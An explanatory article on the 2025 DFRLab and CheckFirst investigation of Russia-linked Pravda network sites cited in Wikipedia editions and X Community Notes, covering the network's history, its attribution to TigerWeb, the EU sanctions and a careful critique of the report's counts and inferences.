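# The 2025 DFRLab and CheckFirst investigation of Pravda network links in Wikipedia and X Community Notes

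## The Pravda network and the March 2025 report

The Pravda network is a group of automated websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin posts from the messaging service Telegram. On 12 March 2025, the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, and the Finnish company CheckFirst published *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, an attempt to measure how far links to those websites had spread to more widely read sites. In it, Amaury Lesplingart and Valentin Châtelet counted 1,907 links to 162 of the network's websites in 44 language editions of Wikipedia. Nearly four fifths of the links were in the Russian and Ukrainian editions. They also found 153 Community Notes (comments that X users write to add context to misleading posts) that mention the websites, mostly to debunk something. When they asked four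 chatbots a few questions, none of the answers included a warning about the source.

*Pravda* is Russian for "truth", and many newspapers have used the word. The network has no links with the Russian outlets of that name, including *Pravda*, once the official paper of the Soviet Communist Party, and the news site Pravda.ru, as the same two authors had pointed out a few weeks earlier in DFRLab's *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025). The Ukrainian online newspaper *Ukrainska Pravda* is also unconnected. Most of the network's older sites do not have "pravda" in their addresses, so searching Wikipedia for the word alone would turn up unrelated sites and miss many that belong to the network.

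### What the sites publish

The sites publish no original reporting. VIGINUM, the French government agency that tracks foreign manipulation of online debate, studied them in late 2023 after it came across one in French. Its report *Portal Kombat* (2024), which gave the network its other name, traced the articles to social media accounts of Russian or pro-Russian figures (mainly on Telegram), Russian news agencies and the official websites of local institutions. Software copies the text, machine-translates it where needed, and posts the result day and night. Five sites published 152,464 articles this way in under three months. Nobody seems to check the output. One French article, copied from the Russian state agency TASS, mistranslated the name of the foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, as "the Column".

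In one example from February 2026, a local Belgian radio station that normally covers entertainment published a short item about a phone call in which President Zelenskyy supposedly told Belgium's prime minister that the situation at the front was "catastrophic". On 3 February, nine Telegram channels and twenty Pravda sites carried the story in a total of eleven languages. No other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet reported the call, and Iryna Adam and Châtelet concluded in DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* that it probably never took place.

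Researchers call this kind of republishing laundering because the new address hides where the material came from. VIGINUM noted that the French site still names its source, such as TASS or a Telegram channel, at the foot of each article, so readers who scroll down can see it. But an internet provider that blocks RT's main address does not block a Pravda site carrying RT's text, and a footnote that links to the copy shows only the copy's address.

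How much of the laundered material is under sanctions is a separate matter. DFRLab's *Russia's Pravda network in numbers*, from April 2025, listed the five news outlets that the network cited most, out of 3.7 million articles:

| Outlet | Articles citing it | Position in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| TASS | 136,000 | Not sanctioned; its director general is |
| RIA Novosti | 99,000 | Restricted since 2024 |
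| Lenta | 89,000 | Banned since February 2025 |
| *Komsomolskaya Pravda* | 59,000 | One correspondent sanctioned |
| RT | 54,000 | Sanctioned since March 2022 |

The three listed outlets that are under EU measures account for 242,000 articles, or less than 7 percent of the total. Their actual share is higher because many Telegram channels repost their content. Still, the EU has never banned the largest single news source, and "sanctions evasion" describes only part of what the network does.

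Few people read the sites directly. VIGINUM found that the five Western-facing sites averaged about 31,000 visits each in November 2023, with the French site lowest at 10,700, and that their posts on Telegram and the Russian network VK drew almost no reaction. The sites did better in search engines, but only on narrow queries. The French site was not among the first results for "France Ukraine", but it was Google's top result for a very specific search about a Palestinian union leader. The network's reach therefore depends a good deal on who else picks up its pages, which DFRLab and CheckFirst set out to count in their March 2025 report.

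### Four generations of sites

The network is much older than the name Pravda, and the Wikipedia result is hard to understand without the dates. VIGINUM sorted 193 sites into three groups, shown in the first three rows below. The last row comes from DFRLab.

| Group | Created | Number | Example | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional sites | 2013 to 2023, mostly in 2013 and 2018 | 147 | crimea-news.com | Towns and regions of Russia and Ukraine |
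| "-news.ru" sites | April and December 2022 | 41 | kherson-news.ru | Mainly Russian speakers in Ukraine |
| "pravda" sites | Live from June 2023 | 5 | pravda-fr.com | Western countries that support Ukraine |
| Subdomains of news-pravda.com | From autumn 2024 | 140 by early 2025 | francais.news-pravda.com | More than 83 countries and regions |

In 2011 a Crimean web developer named Yevgeny Shevchenko helped create Crimea News, a page that gathered headlines from several sources. Lesplingart and Châtelet treat it as version zero of the network. The better-known crimea-news.com, to which most of the Wikipedia links lead, dates from 5 November 2013, a few months before Russia annexed the peninsula. By then Shevchenko had set up dozens of sites for Ukrainian towns, many with "topnews" or "uanews" in the address. Another 25 sites, named after Russian cities and regions, followed on 2 December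 2013. According to the registration times in VIGINUM's annex, all 25 were registered in little over four minutes.

These regional sites mostly covered sport, festivals and local officials. VIGINUM called the content "relatively apolitical, if not inoffensive", though it noted that the sites for Russian towns also carried political material from their sources, including praise for the security services and later for the invasion of Ukraine. A link to one of these sites is therefore weak evidence of anything, since a Wikipedia editor who needed a reference for a regional election in 2016 could have found such a page without knowing what the network would become.

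Thirty-three of the 2022 sites appeared in April, within weeks of the full-scale invasion, and the other eight appeared on 17 December. The sites' source code contained the string "ZOV", letters that Russian forces had painted on their vehicles, and the sites had a section for military correspondents. The five "pravda" sites then used the same formula for readers of French, German, Polish, Spanish and English.

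The network kept growing after VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024. Within weeks the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a fact-checking and research body, confirmed in *Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU* (2024) that the campaign had expanded significantly inside the Union. More batches of sites followed over the year, including 21 Russian-language sites for Ukrainian cities on 3 August. In the autumn the operators moved the "pravda" sites to one address, news-pravda.com, and redirected the old addresses there. An American edition appeared on 4 November, the day before the presidential election, and a section named after Donald Trump followed four days later. By January 2025 the network had editions in Welsh, Basque and Catalan.

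There is good technical evidence for counting a 2013 aggregator of Crimean headlines and a 2025 Welsh propaganda page as parts of one network. VIGINUM found that the 2022 and 2023 sites used the same browser icon and were hosted on neighbouring Russian servers, and it traced the 147 older sites from those server addresses. Lesplingart and Châtelet later established that the older "-news" sites and the Pravda sites fetch their articles through the same internal interface, with identical parameters. This is strong evidence that the sites had common developers, but it does not show that they served a common purpose in 2013.

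### TigerWeb and the sanctions

The common developer is TigerWeb, a small web agency founded by Shevchenko and based in Simferopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea. The second part of VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024) bases this attribution on traces in archived pages. Some of the regional sites once displayed TigerWeb's logo in the footer, next to the Russian words for "development and technical support". Others gave a contact address that belonged to Shevchenko. On TigerWeb's own site, the word "Luhansk" in a list of cities linked to a page named after one of the 2022 sites.

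DFRLab added stronger evidence linking TigerWeb to the news sites. TigerWeb's website and a group of the news sites shared a Google AdSense code, which identifies the account that collects a site's advertising income. In 2015, TigerWeb's website also shared a server address with one of the "uanews" sites. A customer writing in the name of crimea-news.com reviewed TigerWeb favorably after ordering a news aggregator.

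It is less clear who pays for the network. VIGINUM's hypothesis was that TigerWeb works as a contractor for a client unknown to the agency. Shevchenko worked in 2015 and 2016 as a project manager at Krymtechnologii, an IT company under the Russian-backed government of Crimea, and TigerWeb has since had clients close to that government. VIGINUM also saw similarities with Inforos, a group of Russian sites that the United States attributes to Russian military intelligence, but did not claim a direct link. For instance, the two networks registered new domains in similar bursts and paused at about the same time.

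The European Union acted on the attribution with *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/1443 of 15 July 2025*, which added nine people and six organisations, including Shevchenko and TigerWeb, to its sanctions list over Russia's destabilising activities. The Council of the European Union's statement of reasons described TigerWeb as the company that operates Portal Kombat and said it was involved in carrying out policies "attributable to the Government of the Russian Federation". The Council named no client and cited no payment or order from Moscow, so the public evidence on that point remains about the same as what VIGINUM had published. The sanctions freeze assets and ban travel, according to the Kyiv Independent's *EU puts sanctions on Russian individuals, entities over hybrid threats*, and forbid EU citizens and companies to provide funds to those listed.

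None of this takes a website offline. Member states decide whether to block the sites, and in April 2026 DFRLab found them still publishing large amounts of content and easy to reach from within the EU. Ukraine had not sanctioned either Shevchenko or the company.

The most recent figures come from *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (Nelly P., 2026), published by CheckFirst. As of 28 October 2026, the company had collected 15,046,455 articles from 88 websites in 47 languages, dating back to June 2023. The network had added around 18,000 articles a day over the preceding month. The total is about twice CheckFirst's previous figure of a little over 7 million, partly because the company went back through the archives and recovered articles it had missed. Its yearly figures, 6.8 million for 2025 and 5.2 million for 2026 so far, work out at roughly 18,600 and 17,300 articles a day, so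 the network's output has been very high but roughly flat.

Other counts of the network's size differ. In April 2026, Adam and Châtelet reported more than 150 websites and more than eighty languages. The 88 sites in CheckFirst's dataset cannot be the whole network, because the Wikipedia links alone led to 162. The 2025 version of the dataset left out the city-specific and earlier sites aimed at Ukraine, and the new one starts in the month the "pravda" sites went live. Most likely the count of 15 million articles covers the newer sites, while most of the Wikipedia links point to the older ones.

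### How the report came about

Lesplingart is co-founder and chief technology officer of CheckFirst, which builds tools for tracking disinformation, and Châtelet works at DFRLab. The March 2025 report was the second of three pieces they wrote together that spring. The February study described the network's expansion and its ties to TigerWeb. The April piece introduced a public dashboard of what the network publishes. CheckFirst obtained the data for it by working out how the sites' internal interface delivers articles. CheckFirst offers the aggregate figures for free and now also sells subscriptions to the full archive, so it has both a research and a commercial interest in the subject.

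VIGINUM had already mentioned in passing that on 23 December 2023 a user added two pravda-fr.com articles as sources to a day-old French Wikipedia page on a naval operation in the Red Sea. The March report added a systematic search. CheckFirst's announcement, *"Pravda" Network*, described an operation that "aims (and succeeds) at polluting" language models and Wikipedia. Whether the data support that claim depends on what each of three different collections can measure.

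For Wikipedia, the researchers queried the site's programming interface for articles that link to any of the network's domains. They then counted the links by language and domain and used a language model to sort the articles by subject. Volunteers write Wikipedia, and its verifiability policy requires whoever adds a statement to be able to cite a reliable source that directly supports it. Anyone else may remove material that lacks a citation it needs. Edits usually appear immediately, so this checking mostly happens afterwards, and a bad source stays until another volunteer notices it. A link therefore shows that someone used a page as a reference but gives little evidence of why they chose it.

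For X, they searched the Community Notes data that the company makes available for download. Twitter launched the system in 2021 as Birdwatch. Any contributor can propose a note on a post, but according to X the note becomes public only if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, analysed almost two million notes for the Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* and found that the vast majority had stayed in the category "Needs More Ratings", where ordinary users could not see them. The download includes these notes too, so a note in the file may never have been shown publicly on a post.

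The report contains much less material on chatbots. Lesplingart and Châtelet ran what they called a "simple test" on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to see whether the systems would identify content from the network or warn users about it. They illustrated the answers with a collage of screenshots.

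## Links to Pravda sites in 44 Wikipedia editions

CheckFirst searched Wikipedia using a list of known Pravda domains. It found 1,907 links on 1,672 pages, according to DFRLab. The researchers counted the links by month, language and domain.

The link count is the most reliable part of the study, since a page either contains the address or it does not. The total could still be too low if the list of domains had gaps, and it may include a few links that nobody used as a source, such as those in an article about the network. The dates are less clear because the researchers do not explain whether they took them from the citations or from Wikipedia's page histories, which show when each link was added.

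The researchers also do not name the language model that sorted the pages by subject, give its instructions or report how often it put a page in the wrong category. DFRLab says the data is in CheckFirst's GitHub repository, so others could redo the sorting.

| Wikipedia edition | Links | Share of all links |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 922 | 48.3% |
| Ukrainian | 580 | 30.4% |
| English | 133 | 7.0% |
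| French | 28 | 1.5% |
| Bashkir | 28 | 1.5% |
| Chinese (Mandarin) | 25 | 1.3% |
| Tatar | 25 | 1.3% |
| German | 19 | 1.0% |
| Polish | 17 | 0.9% |
| 35 other editions | 130 | 6.8% |

The Russian and Ukrainian editions hold 79 percent of the links. The 35 editions in the last row average fewer than four each, so the figure of 44 languages overstates the spread. The French, German and Polish editions have 64 links in total, though these were among the languages for which the network built its first "pravda" sites.

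DFRLab also uses the same figures for links and articles. It gives 922 and 580 as counts of links, then as counts of Russian "entries" and Ukrainian "affected articles". It does the same with 133 for English and 25 for Chinese, and CheckFirst repeats the Russian and Ukrainian figures in its own summary. The four figures cannot all be article counts, because they add up to 1,660 of the 1,672 affected pages, which would leave 12 pages for the other 40 editions, and each of those must have at least one. The figures are almost certainly counts of links, and DFRLab does not give the number of affected articles in each edition. The article counts are probably only slightly lower, because with 1,907 links on 1,672 pages, at least 1,437 of the pages (86 percent) must have exactly one.

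### What the pages were about

Most of the links led to crimea-news.com. The old "topnews" and "uanews" sites for Ukrainian towns were also among the most cited, especially in the Russian, Ukrainian, Bashkir and Tatar editions. The links in English Wikipedia were more varied. Crimea-news.com was common there, but so were pravda-en.com, news-pravda.com and dnr-news.com, a site about the Donbas. Editors in other languages, above all Chinese, sometimes cited the English versions of the sites.

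A large share of the pages with links were biographies, mostly of Russian and Ukrainian politicians, but also of soldiers, artists and historical figures. In the Russian edition, the links were mainly on pages about people, local politics and the chronology of events. In the Ukrainian edition, they were on pages about military operations and Russian losses. The English pages had the widest range of topics, from international biographies to geopolitics, while the Chinese pages covered well-known incidents of the war, the people involved and military equipment.

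DFRLab describes the Ukrainian pages as strongly concentrated on the war, but it reports that only 6.9 percent of the Ukrainian content and 3.9 percent of the Russian was explicitly about the invasion. If those percentages refer to the linked material, they come to about 40 items in Ukrainian and 36 in Russian. The model may have counted only pages on the invasion itself and put casualty lists and army units in another category, but there is no way to tell without the category definitions.

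The researchers see the Bashkir and Tatar links as a sign that Russia was targeting its domestic audience, and note that Bashkortostan has reportedly had more war deaths than any other Russian region. But 53 links are weak evidence for that conclusion. Wikipedia editors often translate articles from larger editions into smaller ones and copy the references, so some of these links could have come from Russian Wikipedia.

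### Who added the links

DFRLab's account of how the links got into Wikipedia is not entirely consistent. In one passage, it writes that Wikipedia contributors "steadily sourced claims using Pravda news sites", which could describe people who did not know what they were citing. In another, it writes that the sources were "strategically utilized" to record the war as it happened, and that the overlap between biographies in different languages indicates "coordinated content dissemination". DFRLab's later wording is stronger. In *Exposing Pravda*, Châtelet (2025) writes that Russian tropes "are rewriting the story of Russia's war in Ukraine" by posing as authoritative sources on Wikipedia. *The Pravda network*, DFRLab's overview page for the series, states that the network "manipulates Wikipedia".

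The researchers do not identify any editor who added links to Wikipedia on the network's behalf. Their case is based on patterns in the links, and each pattern has a more ordinary explanation.

Most importantly, the researchers found that links to the network appeared much faster after February 2022 and spread to more languages. A campaign would produce this pattern, but so would thousands of volunteers starting to write about a new war just as the network launched 41 sites about the places where it was happening. If the search returned only links that were still on the pages in early 2025, the growth would also look steeper than it was, because older links had had more time to disappear.

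The monthly peaks came in October 2022, May and July 2023 and September 2024 on Russian Wikipedia, and in December 2022, September 2023 and January 2024 on the Ukrainian edition. DFRLab calls these increases "strategic", but the peaks are weak evidence for that because the two editions never peaked in the same month. The September 2024 peak may be due to Russia's regional elections, which are held that month and were one of the main subjects of the Russian pages. A single editor working through a list of local politicians could produce another peak.

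Biographies of ministers and generals who matter in the war will exist in many languages anyway, and translators copy references. It would be more suspicious if articles about the same little-known person had appeared in ten languages within a week, each with a link to a Pravda site. The researchers give no example of this.

The links in the Ukrainian edition are the hardest to explain as part of a pro-Kremlin plan. That edition has almost a third of the links, and after February 2022 the articles containing them increasingly documented Russian casualties and attacks, in plain words such as "invasion" and "losses". Anyone working for Moscow would have little apparent reason to improve the sourcing of those pages. Ukrainian editors, however, had good reason to search Russian local news, because Russia does not actively report its combat deaths. DFRLab itself has used obituaries from local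 Telegram channels to estimate them. Pravda sites copy such channels, so an editor looking for a report of a particular officer's death could easily end up on a Pravda site.

The network is also most visible in narrow searches, and VIGINUM noted that it chooses sources to suit each locality and optimises its pages for search engines. An editor looking for local news could therefore come across the older sites without suspecting anything.

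This explanation works less well for the newer sites. Nobody cited pravda-en.com in 2024 because it was the local paper. Still, people whose job is to check sources have made the same mistake. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation based in London, looked for websites outside the network that had linked to its articles between July 2024 and July 2025. It found 919. ISD's *Link by link* (2025) then examined one page from each of the 303 sites that published in English:

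| How the page treated the Pravda article | Share of pages |
|---|---|
| As a credible source | 81% |
| As Russian, without further warning | 11% |
| As part of a Russia-aligned operation | 3% |
| Link only in a marginal place, such as a comment | 5% |

The pages that treated the articles as credible included some from *The Atlantic*, *Politico* and *Forbes*. About three quarters of the 303 sites mainly published commentary, and only around 5 percent were Russian state-linked. ISD suggests that the network publishes so much about Russia and Ukraine that writers searching for those subjects easily come across it. ISD did not ask the writers how they had found the links, and its "credible" category includes any page that used an article without disclosing its origin. Still, the study shows that many people with no connection to the operation cite it without noticing. Wikipedia's volunteers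 are probably not much better at noticing than journalists.

A closer comparison is a study of Wikipedia links by EUvsDisinfo, the European Union's project on pro-Kremlin disinformation. It covered four outlets that the United States had sanctioned for trying to interfere in the 2020 election: SouthFront, NewsFront, the Strategic Culture Foundation and InfoRos, the group that VIGINUM compared with the Pravda network. For *Pro-Kremlin Disinformation Outlets Referenced by Hundreds of Wikipedia Articles*, published in April 2022, EUvsDisinfo collected the revision history of every article it could find that mentioned one of the outlets and identified the edits that added or removed a reference. At the end of 2021, at least 625 articles cited the four outlets. EUvsDisinfo found nothing suspicious in the timing of the additions or in the main contributors' other activity, and concluded that there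 were "no grounds to believe" that malicious manipulation was behind the references.

That study also shows why the number of links is a poor measure of harm. The most-read article in the set, the English one on Iran, had more than 11,000 views a day. It linked to a Strategic Culture Foundation page that republished a press release from the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, an alliance that includes Russia and China. The release supported the sentence that cited it. DFRLab does not report how many of the sentences with Pravda references were false or misleading. EUvsDisinfo warned, however, that even harmless citations carry a risk, because the more often an outlet is cited, the more respectable it looks to later editors, who may cite it for a false claim.

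ISD and the company CASM Technology had already tested a way to look for coordination, which takes more work than counting links. *Information Warfare and Wikipedia* (Miller, Smith and colleagues, 2022) began with the English Wikipedia article on the Russo-Ukrainian war. Wikipedia had blocked 89 of the 1,766 accounts that had edited the article. Three were malfunctioning bots, and the researchers studied the other 86. Administrators had blocked nearly half of those in connection with sockpuppetry, the use of several accounts by one person to deceive others.

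These 86 accounts had made 681 edits to the article. Analysts checked the 347 web domains that the edits introduced and found 22 edits with links to state-affiliated media. They judged that 16 of these matched Kremlin narratives, for instance by making pro-Western accounts sound less objective. The researchers then drew a map connecting each editor to the state-media pages they had linked to. Two known sockpuppets appeared close together because they had added the same links. The map also led them to an unblocked, unregistered user whose edit repeated a sockpuppet's almost word for word.

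When the researchers extended the search to everything the 86 accounts had edited, the results were more mixed. A list of traffic collisions had the most edits adding state media, at 243, and the page on the Formula One driver Daniel Ricciardo had 19. So even editors barred from Wikipedia often cite state media for ordinary reasons. Miller and colleagues had no comparison group of editors in good standing, and they warned that their method "does not necessarily identify coordination or strategic intent".

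Researchers could do the same with the Pravda links by finding the edit that added each one and checking whether a few accounts added most of them, perhaps in several languages or within a few days of registering. They would then need to compare those accounts with editors who cite ordinary regional news sites, since some clustering is normal on Wikipedia. DFRLab's article contains no such analysis. The French edit that VIGINUM noticed in December 2023 would be worth investigating this way, since the agency did not establish why the user made it.

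There is some evidence that Russian operators take an interest in encyclopedias. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under Western sanctions, that include a plan for an Armenian copy of Wikipedia with pro-Russian insertions. A German project had a target of 100 edited articles a month. These plans are much better evidence of intent than a graph of links, but they concern a different operator and were for websites that the agency would control itself. No comparable evidence about TigerWeb and Wikipedia seems to have emerged. For now, the most likely explanation for most of the 1,907 links is that ordinary editors found the pages by searching, though some links may have been planted.

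### Source bans and the response

Wikipedia's editors can restrict a bad source regardless of why people cite it. On the English edition they can deprecate it by agreeing in a public discussion that nobody should normally use it. According to Wikipedia's deprecated sources page, a bot then usually undoes new links to the source from unregistered users and accounts less than seven days old, while other editors see a warning they can dismiss. Existing citations usually stay until someone reviews them individually. Blacklisting is stricter because the software refuses to save any edit that contains the source's address, and editors mostly reserve it for spam.

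In May 2024 English Wikipedia's list of deprecated sources included RT and Lenta, two of the outlets that the Pravda network copies most, but none of the network's own sites. An editor who cites RT's text from a Pravda domain does not see the warning for RT's address, so laundering also gets around Wikipedia's filters. English Wikipedia set a precedent for dealing with aggregators in 2020, when it deprecated News Break, which republishes snippets from other outlets, and told editors to cite the original sources instead.

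Bans can work well within one edition. In December 2019, an editor on English Wikipedia proposed action against a group of disinformation sites, including SouthFront and NewsFront. The community agreed, and editors removed most of the references. Other editions were free to ignore the decision, and many did. Two years later, EUvsDisinfo still counted 136 Russian, 70 Arabic and 52 Spanish articles that cited one of the four outlets it studied. The editors and administrators whom Miller and colleagues interviewed also said that lists of banned sources differ between languages. A ban on English Wikipedia would therefore affect only 133 of the Pravda links.

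A dispute in early 2026 shows how independent the editions are. Archive.today, a service that stores copies of web pages, had used its visitors' browsers to attack a small blog, and editors then discovered that it had altered some of its stored pages. English Wikipedia, which had almost 700,000 links to the service, decided on 20 February to deprecate it, remove the links and eventually blacklist it. French Wikipedia added it to its own blacklist. But Mitchsavl reported in *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content*, published in Wikipedia's community newspaper, *The Signpost*, that an administrator had turned down a request to block the site on all editions at once, because there were too many links on too many editions and English Wikipedia's decision alone was not enough. The administrator suggested a global discussion. The Pravda network has fewer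 than 2,000 links, so their number would not prevent a global block, but someone would still have to persuade editors outside the English edition.

CheckFirst asked the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that owns Wikipedia, to make sure that its network did not spread disinformation. The Foundation leaves rules on content and sources to the volunteers. In the archive.today case, its safety team followed the discussion and urged editors to weigh the matter carefully, but did not decide for them. The Foundation does sometimes act against people. In September 2021 it banned seven editors linked to a group in mainland China and took administrator powers away from 12 others, because it believed they had infiltrated the community. To do something similar about the Pravda links, it would need to know who had added them.

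The Wikimedia Foundation does not appear to have replied publicly to the March 2025 findings, and none of the 44 editions appears to have announced a clean-up. There also appears to be no later count of the links, so it seems unclear how many of the 1,907 remain. Editors have probably removed some, since they often delete weak sources without announcing it, and any discussion may be on a talk page in Ukrainian or Tatar that few outsiders read. Repeating CheckFirst's search would give the current number fairly quickly. Replacing the links would take longer, because deleting a reference to crimea-news.com from a page about an old local election may leave a true statement without a source. In many cases editors could cite the original source instead, at least where the Pravda page still lists it at the bottom.

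## Community Notes that mention Pravda sites

CheckFirst found the 153 Community Notes by searching X's downloadable file for the network's domains. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) explains that the file contains the text of each note, the number of the post it is about and the labels its writer chose. The file has little information about the post itself, so the search could find a note only if its writer had included a Pravda address. It would have missed any note that debunked a Pravda story by linking to a news agency without naming the site.

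DFRLab dates the notes from late 2023 to early 2025, about a year and a half at most, but later writes that they cover three years. The shorter period fits the domains better, because about 67 of the notes name news-pravda.com or a variant, and the network only moved to that address in autumn 2024. A large part of the collection therefore probably comes from the last few months before the report.

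| Sorted by | Approximate number of notes | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Website | news-pravda.com 67, yaroslavl-news.net 31, pravda-en.com 17, fr.news-pravda.com 9, pravda-fr.com 6 | 130 |
| Language | English 95, Russian 35, French 20, Spanish 6, German 3, Polish 3, other or mixed 5 | 167 |
| Theme | Ukraine 65, politics 30, celebrities 25, manipulated images and video 20, NATO 8, other 15 | 163 |

The website counts add up to less than 153 because DFRLab names only the most common sites. The language counts add up to 167, which is 14 too many. This explains why CheckFirst's summary gives the English share as 57 percent (95 out of 167) rather than 62 percent (95 out of 153). Perhaps the researchers counted bilingual notes twice, or the approximate figures are slightly off, so the numbers in the table are rough.

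The languages are those of the notes, so the mix mostly reflects where X has active volunteers. DFRLab instead takes it as a sign that the network targets audiences strategically.

The second most common website is, surprisingly, yaroslavl-news.net, which is named after a Russian city. Crimea-news.com, which dominated the Wikipedia links, is not among the five sites listed. DFRLab does not explain this. A single very active contributor could be responsible, since Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that the most active tenth of contributors wrote 58 percent of all notes.

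### What the notes used the links for

Most Community Notes that mentioned Pravda sites did so to debunk them, whereas Wikipedia editors mostly linked to Pravda pages as sources. About 110 of the 153 notes included counterevidence, 90 linked to credible outside sources, 70 described the content as fake or fabricated, and 45 referred to Russian propaganda. About ten cited WHOIS data, the public records of who registered a web address. A note can fall into more than one of these categories.

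DFRLab also writes that users "justified" pro-Kremlin narratives with content from Pravda sites, but it does not report how many notes did this, and the number cannot be worked out from the other figures. About 43 notes gave no counterevidence, but some of those may only have warned readers about the site. A note that used a Pravda article to "correct" an accurate post might also have been counted as giving counterevidence.

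The labels in X's file would have helped here. Each writer has to mark the post as either "potentially misleading" or "not misleading", and X never displays notes of the second type (Wack and Warren, 2026, *Fact-check?*). X would therefore not have displayed a note that used a Pravda link to defend a false post, provided its writer marked the post "not misleading", but it could have displayed one that used a Pravda link to attack a true post. The 31 notes about yaroslavl-news.net would be a good place to look for Pravda links used as support, because it was the network's regional sites that Wikipedia editors mistook for ordinary local news.

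### The fake E! News video

About 25 of the notes concerned a single hoax, a video with the logo of the entertainment channel E! News that began to spread on X on 5 February 2025. The video claimed that the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which the Trump administration was dismantling that week, had paid Hollywood actors to visit Ukraine and make President Zelenskyy more popular. According to *No, USAID didn't pay Hollywood actors millions of dollars to visit Ukraine* (Ahmed, 2025), the video put the payments at $20 million for Angelina Jolie, $8 million for Orlando Bloom, $5 million for Sean Penn, $4 million for Ben Stiller and $1.5 million for Jean-Claude Van Damme. DFRLab incorrectly describes the claim as being that Ukraine had secretly paid the actors.

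The notes used several kinds of evidence, some stronger than others:

- The video did not appear on any official E! News platform. This was probably the best evidence, and a spokesperson for E! News confirmed to Ahmed that the video was not authentic.
- Stiller had denied the story and said that he paid for the trip himself. That settled the matter only for Stiller.
- The video misspelled Van Damme's name, which is suspicious but proves little, since real newsrooms make spelling mistakes too.
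- Registration records connected the Pravda domain to Russia. They show where the website comes from but not whether the story is true.
- The news agency AFP had already published fact-checks.

The Pravda network does not seem to have made the video. Oremus and Jiménez (2025), writing for the *Washington Post*, attribute it to Operation Overload, a campaign that puts the logos of real news organisations on fabricated clips. Researchers presume that the campaign has Russian state backing but have not confirmed it. DW's *Fact check* (2025) found that a Pravda site then ran the story, citing the Russian television channel Tsargrad. Ahmed's fact-check calls the Pravda that covered the video "Russia's state-sponsored newspaper", apparently confusing the website with the unrelated newspaper of that name.

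The case is a partial success for Community Notes. X was already showing a note on a post with the video when The Daily Beast reported Stiller's denial. But Donald Trump Jr. and Elon Musk, who owns X and had 220 million followers, had both reposted the video. Three months later, the video was still on X and had more than four million views. It is unclear how many people saw it before the note appeared.

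### The comparison with 2,018 posts

CheckFirst concludes that Community Notes were unable to deal properly with Pravda content on X. Its main evidence is a comparison between the 153 notes and 2,018 posts promoting news-pravda.com that its monitoring tool, CrossOver, collected between January and 7 March 2025. These figures can't be used to calculate the share of posts that volunteers dealt with, even though 153 is about 8 percent of 2,018.

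The notes and the posts cover different periods and different sites. The notes go back to late 2023 and can mention any site in the network, while the posts come from a little over nine weeks (which CheckFirst rounds up to three months) and all promote news-pravda.com. If CheckFirst had counted only notes about that site from the same nine weeks, it would have found at most about 67, and Community Notes would have looked worse.

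The 2,018 posts are also only a sample. DFRLab acknowledges that it could not measure the total, and a larger total would again make Community Notes look worse. But the search missed notes that responded to Pravda content without giving the site's address, and counting those would make Community Notes look better.

Many of the notes may be on posts unlike those in the sample. Someone who posts a fake E! News video has no need to link to a Pravda site, and the note's writer may have mentioned the site to show where else the story had appeared. Several notes can also be about the same post, so 25 notes on the hoax may cover fewer than 25 posts.

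CheckFirst could fairly easily have calculated the actual share of its 2,018 posts that had a note, because every note in X's file includes the ID number of the post it is about. Neither CheckFirst nor DFRLab reports doing this.

Even that rate would treat all posts as equally important. When ISD studied 135 posts from Operation Overload, it found that 134 got little real engagement, with bots providing most of the likes and reposts. The exception was the E! News video. A system that promptly put a note on that video and ignored the rest would have covered less than 1 percent of the posts but most of the real engagement. Some of the 2,018 posts probably had almost no readers either, and others may have linked to a true story or warned people about the site. The share of views that went to false posts without a note would be a more useful measure.

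### How many notes reach the public

DFRLab does not report how many of the 153 notes X displayed, although the same download includes a file with each note's status. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes at X, write in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that a note effectively needs at least ten ratings to reach "Currently Rated Helpful", the status at which X displays it. They also cite a study that found reposts drop by 46 percent after a note is attached.

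The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (DDIA), a research group, analysed all 1.76 million Community Notes from January 2021 to March 2025 and found that more than 90 percent were never published, as Fortune (2025) reported. That period includes all of CheckFirst's notes. If the notes about Pravda sites were published at no more than the average rate, the public saw at most about 15 of the 153.

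Ninety of the notes that mention Pravda sites cited outside sources, which could have helped them somewhat, since notes that do so are more likely to be rated helpful. But their subject, Russia's war in Ukraine, is divisive in many countries, and this probably worked against them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) studied 1.9 million notes alongside data on political opinion in 13 countries. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, they argue that requiring agreement across political lines leaves too much divisive content without a note.

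Checking each note's status once would not be enough, because notes can disappear after being displayed. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that 30.2 percent of displayed notes later disappeared, and that notes on political posts were more likely to disappear than others. Researchers would need each note's status history to determine whether and when readers could see it.

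Notes are also slow to appear. In Razuvayevskaya and colleagues' data, the first helpful note on a post took a median of 15.3 hours and an average of 65.7 hours. DDIA's average for notes that went live in 2025 was much longer, at 14 days, according to Fortune. The studies used different notes and methods, and a few very late notes can raise an average a lot, so the median is a better guide to the typical case. But 15 hours is still slow for a video that the platform's owner has just shared. X began piloting a new scoring method in November 2025 to speed up the process, according to a public comment submitted to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions.

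Wack and Warren come closest to the comparison that CheckFirst needed. They took 29,294 posts that X users had asked Grok, the platform's chatbot, to verify in January and February 2026, and looked up each one in the notes file. They found that 84.4 percent had no note and only 3.3 percent had one on display. Many of these posts did not need a note, since about half of Grok's clear verdicts were that the post was true. But each post in the sample had been doubted by at least one person, so posts that link to a Pravda site and that nobody questions would probably get even fewer notes.

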